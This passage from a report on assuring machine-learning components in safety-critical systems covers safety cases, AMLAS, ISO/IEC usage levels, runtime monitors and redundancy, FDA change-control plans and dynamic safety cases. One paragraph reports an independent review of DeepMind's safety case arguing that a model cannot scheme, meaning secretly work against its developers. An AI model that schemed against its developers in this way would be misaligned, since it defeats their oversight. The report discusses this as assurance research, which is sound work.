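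England's National Health Service has adapted AMLAS for healthcare in its *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023. The guidance keeps the six stages but adds requirements and a role for clinicians. Clinicians help to set requirements, judge the data, test the installed system and describe the operating environment, which in a hospital is the path a patient takes through care. Manufacturers must add a requirement on drift in stage 2 and show in stage 6 that they have met it.

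The guidance warns that a model can score highly overall and still fail on rare forms of a disease, and that a hospital's past records may be biased. The manufacturer will not always be on site, so it and the hospital must agree on who monitors the model and who manages changes. Manufacturers must also consider qualities such as trust and explainability, which they may be able to assess only by judgement. The guidance sets no numerical thresholds for any of this, so manufacturers must choose and defend their own.

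### Criticisms and replies

The most damaging criticism of safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. The people who write them have to persuade a regulator that a system is safe, and people who look for supporting evidence usually find some. Published examples suggest that few writers record their doubts. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched papers from 2004 to 2024 for safety arguments that included "defeaters", meaning reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. Many papers presented part of a safety case but no defeaters. Even with the researchers' own work on small drones included, the study had only six arguments that met its criteria. Companies may record more doubts in private than researchers do in papers, where space is short.

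Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, responds directly to this criticism. It requires developers to look for defeaters and then either refute each one or openly accept the remaining risk. An obvious defeater for the locomotive is that a network five times too unreliable could easily pass the test. The company could run a much larger test, or add a second sensor so that the network doesn't need to be as reliable. GSN now has symbols for defeaters too. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence does not establish it. The locomotive defeater is undercutting, because the network may be reliable enough even though the test does not show it.

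Assurance 2.0 also allows only five kinds of step in an argument. Developers may make a claim more specific, replace it with an equivalent one, split it into parts, derive it by calculation or support it with evidence. They justify a step with a side claim, for example that the people in the locomotive's test resemble those who work at the depot. They aim to be so confident in their conclusion that no credible new information would change it. This standard is demanding, and developers can't be certain they have thought of every defeater.

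Chen and colleagues add that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to check that an argument covers everything relevant. They propose a template for self-driving vehicles with 15 steps, from gathering requirements to maintenance. At each step, developers make claims about six factors, including the people, tools and methods involved, which gives 90 claims that then need evidence. The template makes omissions less likely, but a team under pressure could treat it as a form to fill in, a habit safety cases were meant to prevent.

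Some teams write the safety argument after making the decisions it is meant to inform. Chen and colleagues note that developers sometimes use GSN to document choices they have already made. In a research example given by Imrie and colleagues, a team applied three stages of AMLAS to a finished reinforcement-learning component for an autonomous vehicle. An argument written that late can reveal a gap in the data, but by then filling it means repeating much of the project. SMIRK's developers built a prototype before applying AMLAS and found that they could still use what they had learned. This seems a reasonable compromise if the team is willing to throw the prototype away.

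Chen and colleagues also find AMLAS weak on models that keep learning after release. Stage 6 requires monitoring and a plan for when the assumptions are violated, but the method was designed for models that stay fixed. Paterson and colleagues accept that how to keep evidence valid throughout a system's life is an open question. They plan to extend AMLAS to cover it, which would mean updating the safety case while the system is in operation.

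The last complaint is that AMLAS relies mostly on manual work. Chen and colleagues report little tool support for managing evidence or generating the argument. York offers a prototype add-on, dating from May 2022, for the drawing program Microsoft Visio. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, it guides users through the activities and builds the safety case as they add artefacts. Such a tool saves drawing time and shows where artefacts are missing, but someone still has to judge whether the artefacts support the claims.

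### How well reviewers find flaws

That judgement is difficult in a large safety case. One for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Yu and colleagues explain that reviewers may first have to find the argument in the text, which can lead them to check the presentation instead of the reasoning. Reviewers also usually know less about the system than its developers, who may leave out what seems obvious to them.

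Careful outside review can still find many faults in a safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an independent review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, or secretly work against its developers. Two reviewers took separate branches of the argument, checked the logic of every element and then criticised each other's work. They found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, unjustified steps and unresolved defeaters. These are faults in reasoning, so reviewers could find the same kinds in a safety case for a train or a medical device.

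Yu and colleagues tested whether four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) could review four assurance cases, including safety cases, from health care, cars and computing. The models produced 960 reviews, which a human assessor rated from 1 (best) to 5. With step-by-step instructions and a sample review, DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging about 1.2 for informativeness, 1.9 for coherence and 2.7 for usefulness.

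DeepSeek-R1 identified that the safety case for an infusion pump claimed to prevent overdoses without giving any evidence. A claim about underdoses had the same label but did have evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed to distinguish the two claims and reported that both were unsupported. All four models sometimes reported nonexistent problems of this kind, and they often criticised references to documents they had not been given. Their agreement about quality ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

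Much more capable models have since replaced all four, so current ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But no reviewer, human or AI, can assess evidence without seeing it, so companies would have to supply the cited documents as well as the argument. The ratings also reflect one person's opinion of the reviews, not the share of flaws they caught. To measure that share, researchers could plant known flaws in a safety case and count how many the reviewers find, much as a team can test a checkpoint with a deliberately bad model.

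## Limiting the safety role of the learned component

The most critical systems are allowed about one dangerous failure per billion hours of operation, or one in 114,155 years. Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, contrast this with the 99% accuracy that many AI developers would call excellent. At that accuracy, a network that gives one answer a second makes 36 mistakes an hour. Better training can narrow this gap, but a team may never be able to prove that the gap is closed.

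Engineers who take the third position try to avoid needing that proof. They let the network do the work it is good at and prevent harm with a simpler part that conventional methods can verify. The strictest checkpoints then apply to the simpler part. Industrial boilers have long worked this way, with a relief valve that opens at a set pressure regardless of what the controller does. If the simpler part works, the network's mistakes may waste time or money but don't injure anyone. EASA's cap at DAL C is partly based on the same reasoning, because it leaves the most critical aircraft functions to conventional parts.

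### Usage levels and technology classes

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers three uses of AI. Developers can use AI inside a safety function, which brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. They can use a conventional safety function to guard equipment that AI controls. They can also use AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The report divides these uses into six usage levels.

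| Level | Role of the AI | Invented example from the locomotive depot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can make the function's decisions | A network decides when to apply the emergency brake |
| A2 | Works inside a safety-related system but cannot make those decisions | A network looks for faults in the brake sensors |
| B1 | Helps to develop a function that can then make automated decisions | An AI tool writes the braking logic |
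| B2 | Helps with development, without automated decisions by the function | An AI tool suggests test cases |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A scheduling network changes how often the locomotive meets people |
| D | Is outside the safety function and too well isolated to affect it | A network on a separate computer forecasts fuel use |

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a second scale, which grades the technology by whether engineers can develop and review it with existing techniques. They can do so for Class I technology, only partly for Class II, and not at all for Class III. A deep neural network is unlikely to be Class I, because code reviews and coverage measures are poorly suited to it.

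The usage level and the class determine what the developer has to do. A Class I component can follow existing standards even at level A1. If a developer cannot show compliance with those standards directly, ISO/IEC suggests selecting the properties the component needs and deriving acceptance criteria for them. Mariani (2023), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, lists what these criteria must specify, including what counts as a correct output, which inputs the evaluation covers and when verification is complete. At level D, existing risk reduction measures control the hazard, so the developer can use the AI without such criteria.

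Moving a network from A1 to D therefore removes most of the safety requirements on it without improving it. This gives developers an incentive to claim level D, so someone independent should check the claim. Flehmig and colleagues, for example, designed an AI system for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. It estimates the size of a leak from early sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread, which gives operators time to act. An independent conventional controller shuts everything down if the hydrogen reaches a flammable concentration. On data from a test channel, the average error of the concentration forecasts was less than twice the sensors' precision.

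Flehmig and colleagues assign the system to level D because the shutdown works whatever the AI does. But ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, which these forecasts are meant to do. If operators come to rely on the forecasts, bad ones could delay their response and leave more leaks for the shutdown system to handle. A shutdown system that has to act ten times as often will fail ten times as often, so level C seems the better fit.

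These levels and classes are still only guidance. A joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is turning TR 5469 into a technical specification, TS 22440, according to BSI. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. Part 2 will give guidance and part 3 examples. The comment period on part 3's committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, and Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development in October. The specification will not confine AI to level D. The uses listed in Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440* (2026), a consultancy's webinar notice, include identifying objects and deciding how a robot behaves.

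### A runtime monitor with a simple fallback

In the simplest architecture, the learned controller proposes an action and a conventional monitor checks whether a fallback could still keep the system safe after that action. If so, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the fallback takes over while it can still keep the system safe.

Suppose the depot locomotive had a second network that chose its speed to save fuel. A monitor could read the locomotive's position and brake when the distance to the end of the track fell to the stopping distance at 15 km/h, which is 24 metres, plus a margin. The network could then propose any speed up to 15 km/h, and the locomotive would not run off the end as long as the monitor, position sensor and brakes worked. Some monitors check the network's commands, and others, like this one, check the state of the equipment. Checking the state gives the network more freedom,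 but works only if the state changes slowly enough for the fallback to act.

A monitor like this needs only a few lines of code. IEC 61508 advises against AI from SIL 2 upwards, and *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) lists the properties behind that advice, including simplicity, predictable behaviour and a testable design. The monitor can have all three even if the network has none. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019) makes a similar case for a "safe track" that engineers can certify by conventional means.

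*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* describes an arrangement in which the network counts as unrelated to safety, but engineers must develop the monitor to the integrity level originally assigned to the network. They must also show that the two are sufficiently independent, considering both common-cause and cascading failures. In a common-cause failure, a single event, such as the loss of a shared power supply, disables both. In a cascading failure, one part causes the other to fail, as when the network overloads a shared computer and delays the monitor.

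#### Checks for perception

Perception often has no simple check of this kind. A monitor that checks whether anyone is on the track has to detect people itself, and if a short conventional program could do that, the company would not need the network.

One way to limit the network's safety role is to have it produce an answer that is easier to check than to find. *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (Henon, 2025) describes a proof of concept from the International Union of Railways. A network marks the path of the clear track ahead in the image from a train's front camera. A safety controller without machine learning then looks for a rail along each side of that path in the image from a second camera. It checks that the rails are parallel, 1,435 millimetres apart, and no steeper or more tightly curved than real track. If the rails pass, the controller calculates how far the path extends;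 otherwise, it reports a free distance of zero.

The network reached about 90% accuracy after training on only 650 images from a train simulator game. That accuracy is far too low for a railway, but Henon's safety argument relies on the claim that only free track can look like two parallel lines the right distance apart, and not on the network.

This claim is doubtful if the obstacle is a person. Someone 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, standing midway between the rails, would hide a strip of ground no more than about 1.15 metres wide from a camera 3 metres above the track. Both rails would remain visible. A fitter kneeling beside the track might not hide either rail. The controller reliably checks that the rails are visible, which is easier than checking that nobody is there. Henon presents the design as a proof of concept and says that a real system would combine several kinds of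 sensor.

### Redundant channels

Another way to depend less on a network is to add a second channel that does the same job. An identical copy is enough to detect hardware faults. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) describes how the most critical car components run the same software on two identical processor cores, with one running slightly behind the other. A fault that hits both cores at once therefore causes different errors in each, which a simple comparison reveals.

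Running a second copy of a network and comparing the outputs doesn't protect against the network's wrong answers. If the network mistakes a crouching fitter for a toolbox, the copy will too, and the outputs will match. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* therefore recommends giving the copies different inputs, or using different models that separate teams train on different data.

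If three detectors each miss 1% of people and their errors are independent, a majority vote misses about three people in 10,000. But if all three teams collected too few images of kneeling people, and all three detectors miss the same 0.5% of people as a result, the vote misses at least 50 in 10,000.

The same paper suggests that simultaneous errors by three or more diverse networks could count as a "safe fault", a term from ISO 26262 for failures that need no further safety measures. This stretches a rule about hardware parts, which can fail independently. Networks tend to fail on the same difficult images, even when different people built them. Under the paper's proposal, each network may still need safety measures for the integrity level originally assigned.

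Combining different models can still make perception errors easier to detect, as railway researchers reported in a December 2025 abstract published by SCSC, a British club for safety engineers. The German project safe.trAIn (2025), which works on driverless regional trains, has also explored redundant architectures.

### The locomotive gets a radar

The depot locomotive's camera network may miss at most one person in 50,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. Suppose the company adds a radar that catches 99% of the people the camera misses, and the brakes engage if either sensor detects someone. Both sensors must now miss the same person before the locomotive fails to brake, so the camera's allowed miss rate is

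2 × 10⁻⁵ / 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻³,

or one person in 500. That is a hundred times less strict and much easier to test. The network is still part of the safety function, though, because a radar that caught 99% of all the people on the track would miss 500 times too many on its own.

The radar's 99% detection rate has to apply to people the camera misses. A radar that detects 99% of people overall might do much worse with these, for instance if a kneeling fitter is both hard for the camera to see and a weak radar reflector. The safety engineers can multiply the two overall miss rates only if the sensors fail independently.

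Fog is one reason they might not. Radar normally works well in fog, but suppose that the company has mounted this one behind the same cover as the camera. Fog blinds the camera and also leaves a film of water on the cover, which weakens the radar signal until the radar detects nobody. The locomotive is supposed to stay parked in fog, but a bank of fog drifts in while it is running. If this affects one encounter in 1,000, the share of people that both sensors miss is

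0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.002 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00102,

which is 51 times the limit. The company should expect a harmful collision about every 200,000 hours instead of every ten million. Over all weather, the radar now catches only about two-thirds of the people the camera misses. Improving either sensor's performance in clear weather would hardly help, because the foggy encounters alone are 50 times the limit.

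Engineers could mount the radar separately, behind a heated cover. They could also add a conventional visibility sensor that stops the locomotive when fog arrives, which would support the goal left undeveloped in the locomotive's safety case. If the visibility sensor works in 99% of these encounters, one encounter in 100,000 still happens in fog with both the camera and the radar blind. That uses up half the allowance, so the camera can miss at most one person in 1,000 in clear weather. This keeps most of the gain from the radar, but it depends on identifying what could disable the camera and radar at the same time.

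### Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Instead of adding a sensor, engineers can try to detect inputs that the network may handle poorly. An out-of-distribution detector estimates how closely each input resembles the training data. One common method compares the pattern of activity inside the network with the patterns that the training images produced. Another uses a second network trained to compress images and rebuild them, which it usually does badly with unfamiliar ones. If an input is more unusual than a threshold set by the engineers, the system disregards the network and uses its fallback.

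Hodge and colleagues list several causes of unfamiliar inputs, including a blurred camera and heavier fog or rain than designers expected. Many of these are covariate shifts, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the correct answer for each input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, fog doesn't change the correct label for a person, but the network has been trained on too few images of people in fog to recognise them reliably.

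A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs does not reliably identify the network's errors, because the network can process an unfamiliar input correctly and get a familiar one wrong. The locomotive's first training set included a few images of people kneeling at night. The network did not learn to recognise such people from them, but a detector might still have treated similar images as normal. A detector would also find nothing unusual if the network missed ordinary pedestrians because engineers had chosen poor training settings.

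The best detection rate for unfamiliar inputs in the motor experiments by Scholz and colleagues was about 78%. If every dangerous error came from unfamiliar inputs, catching 78% of them would reduce dangerous errors by a factor of about 4.5, compared with a factor of 100 for the locomotive's radar. SMIRK's safety cage sometimes rejected the road worker, a real hazard. Both are small research systems, and a detector built for one application could do better. On this evidence, though, unfamiliar-input detection is a useful extra layer but a poor substitute for a second sensor.

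### SAFEXPLAIN's safety patterns

SAFEXPLAIN combined these architectures into safety patterns, reusable designs for different degrees of responsibility. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* describes three degrees, in which the model provides complementary information about safety, intervenes in how the system manages safety, or carries out the safety function itself, which corresponds to level A1.

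The project also developed three checks on a model's predictions. The first looks for unfamiliar inputs, such as a dog in front of a system trained only on people. The second assesses whether the model can be trusted on a particular input that resembles the training data, which addresses some of the errors the first check cannot find. The third looks for inputs that contain too little information, such as an image of overlapping objects.

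The best-documented example, the spacecraft case study, uses Safety Pattern 2, which AIKO describes as a combination of redundancy, diagnostics and supervision. Diagnostics look for faults in the sensors and the model, and a safety control module continuously assesses whether docking is still feasible. The network that locates the satellite influences the decision but does not make it alone. insideHPC reports that engineers can replace the blocks, so the same structure can be used for cars and trains.

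AIKO ran the demonstration on a single NVIDIA computer. On a real spacecraft, a power failure or overheating in that computer could disable the network and its supervision together, so the designers would need to separate them or provide a backup elsewhere.

The model has more responsibility in the railway case. *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (AI-on-Demand Platform, 2023) describes learned and conventional software that together implement the safety function. A pattern can limit the damage from a wrong prediction there, but the developer still needs evidence about the network.

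### Which phases carry the burden

Most of the important decisions move to the phases before data collection. During concept and hazard analysis, engineers must find a safe state and work out which events could defeat several protections at once. In the requirements phase, they divide the allowed failure rate among the parts. A reviewer of the locomotive's requirements should ask for the reasons behind the 99% before asking about the network.

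The checkpoints for data, training and model verification still apply to the network, but they are less demanding. Learned monitors, which include most out-of-distribution detectors, need their own data and verification. Conventional monitors and fallbacks go through an ordinary V-model at the full integrity level.

Integration then becomes the hardest test, because the parts can fail together for the first time. Testers should check the radar on encounters that the camera missed, wet the cover, cut the power and overload the computer. In operation, the locomotive can log every encounter in which only one sensor detected the person. A rise in these encounters would suggest that one of the sensors is deteriorating. The log cannot record people whom both sensors missed, so the company also has to collect near-miss reports from staff.

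The company should also repeat the joint tests before releasing a retrained camera network. The new version could have a lower miss rate and still be more dangerous if the radar misses the same people.

### False alarms and safe states

Every added protection can act when it shouldn't. If the locomotive's camera causes a false stop every ten hours and its radar, triggered by metal wagons, causes one every hour, the locomotive makes 11 false stops in ten hours. Requiring both sensors to agree before braking would prevent most of these stops, but the locomotive would hit anyone that either sensor missed.

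An out-of-distribution detector may be worse because it checks every image. At ten images a second, a false alarm rate of 0.1% means 36 false alarms an hour. Waiting half a second to see whether an alarm persists would remove many of them, but the locomotive travels about two metres in that time and has only one metre to spare.

False alarms are disruptive and can be dangerous. Flehmig and colleagues built their forecasts mainly to avoid the disruption of an emergency shutdown during hydrogen refuelling. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, and depot staff who get tired of false stops may switch the radar off.

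Designers can reduce this drawback with a graded response. If an alarm is doubtful, the locomotive could slow to 5 km/h, where it needs only about four metres to stop, and brake fully if the alarm persists. The hydrogen system similarly warns operators early and keeps the shutdown in reserve.

A graded response must still end in a safe state. The locomotive can stop, and a refuelling station can close its valves. A car can also stop, but stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. An aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback must be able to control it until it lands. If a pilot is aboard, the fallback can be to hand over control and abandon the approach. Without a pilot aboard, the aircraft needs a fallback that can find a runway, and if that requires another neural network, the developer must assure both networks.

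## Continuing approval after release

The depot locomotive's authorisation went out of date when the new workshop opened, although nothing in the locomotive had changed. Engineers who take the fourth position expect this to happen to most approvals, because hospitals buy new scanners, towns put up new road signs, and developers retrain models to correct mistakes. An approval can be partly out of date when a regulator grants it. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Fibresolve, software that looks for signs of a lung disease in CT scans, but the scans in its main test dated from 2005 to 2018. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* warns that the results may not hold for modern equipment, and notes that doctors have since revised their diagnostic guidelines.

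One-time approval can also discourage repairs. If every update needs a full application, users keep the flawed version while they wait. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that such bottlenecks could delay improvements for patients. But if updates need no approval, nobody outside the company has to check them. Advocates of continuing approval would therefore make the lifecycle a loop, in which developers use operating data to improve the system and every change passes a checkpoint.

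### The FDA's lifecycle approach

The FDA calls its version the total product lifecycle approach, which *From Bench to Bedside* describes as oversight that runs from a device's design to its use in the real world. Tazbaz and Nicol's *A Lifecycle Management Approach toward Delivering Safe, Effective AI-enabled Health Care* adapts the phases of ordinary software development to AI, including one phase for operation and monitoring and another for evaluating real-world performance. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also covers plans to detect drift after release.

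The main tool for managing updates is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which is approved with a medical device and lets the manufacturer later make specified changes without a new application. Normally, a manufacturer needs permission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Congress created this exception in December 2022, and it covers all medical devices, according to an FDA presentation.

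The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) contains the detailed advice for AI. The FDA (2025) reissued it under the same title in August 2025. Manufacturers don't have to follow the guidance, but they must follow their own authorised plan. If they depart from that plan, the FDA may seize the device.

A plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists each change the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description also states how often updates will happen, whether people or software will make them, and whether all devices will get the same version. The FDA will consider automatic updates, but EASA does not currently accept systems that keep learning in service.

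The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will carry out and test each change. It specifies what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or signs of drift, and how the manufacturer will keep test data from the developers. It sets acceptance criteria in advance. If an update fails them because of the planned change, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the update. The protocol also covers how the manufacturer will monitor changes and tell users about them.

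In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. For example, one change might raise the threshold for an alarm while another admits images from a noisier scanner. Each may be acceptable alone, but together they could suppress too many genuine alarms.

The FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with hypothetical devices.

| Device | Change allowed under its plan | Change that needs a new application |
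|---|---|---|
| Monitor that detects when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms while sensitivity stays within a set margin | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use on more smartphones with good enough cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
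| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes in X-rays | Higher sensitivity and support for more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

In the ventilator example, the manufacturer makes the change it planned but needs a new application because it cannot run the test it promised. Changing the plan also generally requires a new application.

With a PCCP, the regulator approves the criteria and the manufacturer decides whether each update meets them. The manufacturer therefore has to set its criteria before it sees the results. The weakness is that those results may never get an outside review. Even when a manufacturer later applies for a different change, the FDA does not intend to revisit whether updates made under the plan were adequate.

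### Fibresolve's plan and first update

Fibresolve reports whether a scan suggests idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Only specialists may use it, alongside other tests. Its manufacturer, Imvaria, obtained FDA clearance for a PCCP on 7 November 2025 (FDA, 2025). The plan allows three kinds of change: a new model architecture, new training data, and inputs besides the scan. Each new version must perform at least as well as the previous one, within a margin, under the statistical standards of the original clearance.

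The plan's public summary gives little detail and omits the margin. For all three changes, it lists the same risk (reduced clinical performance or generalisability) and the same remedy (running the model on test data and testing the code).

Imvaria has since used the plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), which Imvaria's chief executive co-wrote, compares the new version with the original. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air they can breathe out after a full breath). If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

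Both versions analysed the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had IPF. Version 1 identified 34 of these and version 2 identified 37. Among the 217 patients without IPF, false positives fell from 29 to 26. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and the published figures imply that version 2 classified eight of them correctly. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the improvement may be due to chance.

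However, the plan required only evidence that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 in either sensitivity (the share of IPF patients it identifies) or specificity (the share of other patients it correctly leaves unflagged). Version 2 easily met both requirements.

A margin like this can allow a slow decline. If three successive updates each lose four points of sensitivity, each is within ten points of its predecessor, but the third is 12 points below the original. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each update with both the original and the latest version. Fibresolve's public summary lists only a comparison with the prior version. For the first update, the prior version is the original, so the difference will matter only from the second update.

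Testing on the same patients makes it easier to attribute a difference to the software, but the scans are still from 2005 to 2018. The original doubt about modern scanners, which the FDA wanted Imvaria to address with a study after release, therefore also applies to version 2. A PCCP that reuses old standards can also repeat their faults. The FDA had objected to the original study's main criteria, under which Imvaria compared sensitivity with that of experts applying strict criteria, and specificity with a fixed 80%. The FDA thought both comparisons favoured the device.

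### How many devices have a plan

PCCPs are still uncommon. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. For 72% of the plans, the researchers found all four items they looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, a plan for notifying users and an impact assessment. They call the low uptake a missed opportunity but have not identified the barriers. Because so few plans are in use, the case for PCCPs still rests mostly on their design rather than on results.

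A revised FDA regulation on manufacturers' quality systems, which incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, took effect in February 2026. Manufacturers must make any change under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) within such a system. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a PCCP is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement.

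The European Union's AI Act similarly exempts a substantial modification from a new conformity assessment if the provider defined and documented the change during the first one, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains. The Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be, so a European manufacturer may not know in advance whether its plan will be accepted.

### Adding operations to the W

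Software companies already use a development loop called DevOps, which joins development and operations. A team plans, codes, builds and tests a new version, then releases, deploys, operates and monitors it, and uses what it learns to plan the next one. Much of the testing is automatic, and releases are frequent.

*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2025) proposes joining the DevOps loop to EASA's W-shaped process. The first four DevOps steps fit the W well. Planning corresponds to setting requirements, coding to preparing the data and the training process, building to training the model and installing it on its target computer, and testing to the verification steps that follow. The W ends with testing, so it has no counterpart to the other four DevOps steps.

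Christensen and colleagues add an operations phase, in which monitoring can lead the team to reconsider the learned component and improve it in the next round. They also start earlier, with a "concept of operations" document in which everyone involved agrees what the system is for and how people will use it. If that document changes, engineers must recheck whether the operating conditions still suit both the whole system and the learned component. High-level requirements stay fixed so that separately developed subsystems remain compatible, but each subsystem's detailed requirements can change.

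Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that aviation cannot simply copy the software industry. Aircraft hardware cannot change with every iteration, and certification depends on documentation, which DevOps teams keep to a minimum. Approval is probably the tightest limit on updates. If any update to certified software requires a new certification, as Luettig and colleagues report, a manufacturer that retrained its runway detector every month would have to wait for the authority each time. An aviation counterpart to the PCCP could shorten that wait for small changes.

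### What to test again after retraining

When programmers fix a fault in conventional software, they can often trace which functions the new code affects and retest those. Retraining a neural network can change nearly all its weights, even if the team adds only a few examples, so nobody can trace which behaviour will stay the same.

Suppose the depot's fitters get new dark uniforms, and the company adds 600 encounters with people wearing them to its 30,000 training encounters and retrains the network. The old and new networks might each miss 20 people in a large test, but if both miss only 12 of the same people, the new network misses eight whom the old one detected. Similarly, version 2 of Fibresolve was more accurate overall than version 1 but misclassified two patients whom version 1 had classified correctly.

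A test report applies to one set of weights, so the company has to replace much of its evidence.

| Evidence for the locomotive | After retraining on new data |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis, requirements and ODD | Keep, unless the use or the depot has changed or field data reveal a new hazard |
| Data checks | Recount every combination of conditions, audit the new labels, and confirm that no test recordings have entered the training set |
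| Training records and tuning results | Replace |
| Model verification | Repeat for every condition, not only the new uniforms |
| Conversion to the onboard computer | Repeat, including the comparison before and after |
| Joint tests with the radar | Repeat, because the new network may miss the same people as the radar |
| Detector for unfamiliar inputs | Refit and test again if it depends on the network or its training data |
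| Tests of the brakes and power supply | Keep if the hardware and interfaces are the same |
| Safety case | Link each claim to the new evidence and review any claim that has lost its support |

Model verification is the most expensive item. The locomotive's test used 12,000 encounters, but only about 80 occur at the depot each year, over 8,000 running hours. Collecting a new set from normal traffic would take 150 years, so the testers have to stage encounters with volunteers. The company therefore has a good reason to combine several improvements into one update.

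Testers can also use a fixed test set to compare versions and a fresh one to estimate how well the new version performs. The limit on verification attempts should cover updates too.

### Safety cases that follow field data

A PCCP covers changes that the manufacturer makes. Changes in the system's surroundings need another mechanism, because someone who builds a workshop near a railway may not know that a safety argument depends on how many people cross the track.

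Developers can use a dynamic safety case, which connects the claims and assumptions in their safety argument to measurements from operation. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is one of these measurements with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, part of the argument is in doubt and someone has to act. An overall accuracy figure is less useful because it does not identify which claim has failed.

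The locomotive might have these four, with invented thresholds.

| Indicator | Threshold | What is in doubt | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with people on the track | More than 30 in 2,000 running hours | The assumption of one per 100 hours | Cut running hours and return to the requirements |
| People already on the track whom the camera first detects less than 35 metres away | Two in 20 encounters | The network's miss rate | Roll back if the problem began with an update; otherwise stop |
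| False stops | Twice the rate of the previous version | The assumption that staff will leave the protections switched on | Roll back |
| Running in fog | Any occurrence | The claim that the locomotive stays parked in fog | Stop until the safety authority agrees to restart |

The first threshold balances false alarms against missed changes. At one encounter per 100 hours, the company expects 20 encounters in 2,000 hours (about three months). Random variation would push the count above 30 about 1.3% of the time. If the true rate doubled, the count would exceed 30 about 94% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 25 would make smaller changes easier to detect but raise the false alarm rate to about 11%.

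The company needs indicators that change before anyone is hurt, such as late detections. Harmful collisions are too rare to be a useful indicator. At the rate the safety board tolerates, a single locomotive would have one about every 1,250 years.

The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider criteria for rolling back an update, which means returning to an earlier version. Rolling back helps if the update caused the problem, but it may not help if the surroundings changed. For example, if the company rolls back the network it retrained for the dark uniforms, the fitters will still be wearing those uniforms. The locomotive would then have to stop, or run only when nobody is working nearby.

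The safety authority should make a new approval decision if the locomotive needs a wider ODD, if staff discover a hazard missing from the analysis, or if the repair goes beyond the changes already agreed. Software can recalculate the indicators and flag a claim they no longer support, but it should not loosen a threshold to make the claim true again. Whoever approved the threshold should make that decision. Dynamic safety cases are less mature than ordinary ones, and AMLAS does not yet cover them.

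### The risk of releasing first and monitoring later

Critics fear that companies will test less before release if they can promise to monitor their products afterwards. A company earns nothing from a product until release, so it has an incentive to postpone expensive studies. For Fibresolve, the FDA accepted evidence of "a small probable benefit" and required the company to reduce the uncertainty later. This approach is defensible for an uncommon disease with little data, when specialists review every result, but it would be reckless for a driverless locomotive, which could kill the first person it fails to detect.

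Monitoring also depends on reports from the field, which may be incomplete. A manufacturer can recall a faulty device only after someone notices the fault. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will track misdiagnoses that do not count as adverse events. Even a conscientious hospital may learn the correct diagnosis late. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report a median of 213 days from first assessment to final diagnosis among the patients used to test Fibresolve. If the software misses the disease and nobody orders further tests, the error may never appear in the records.

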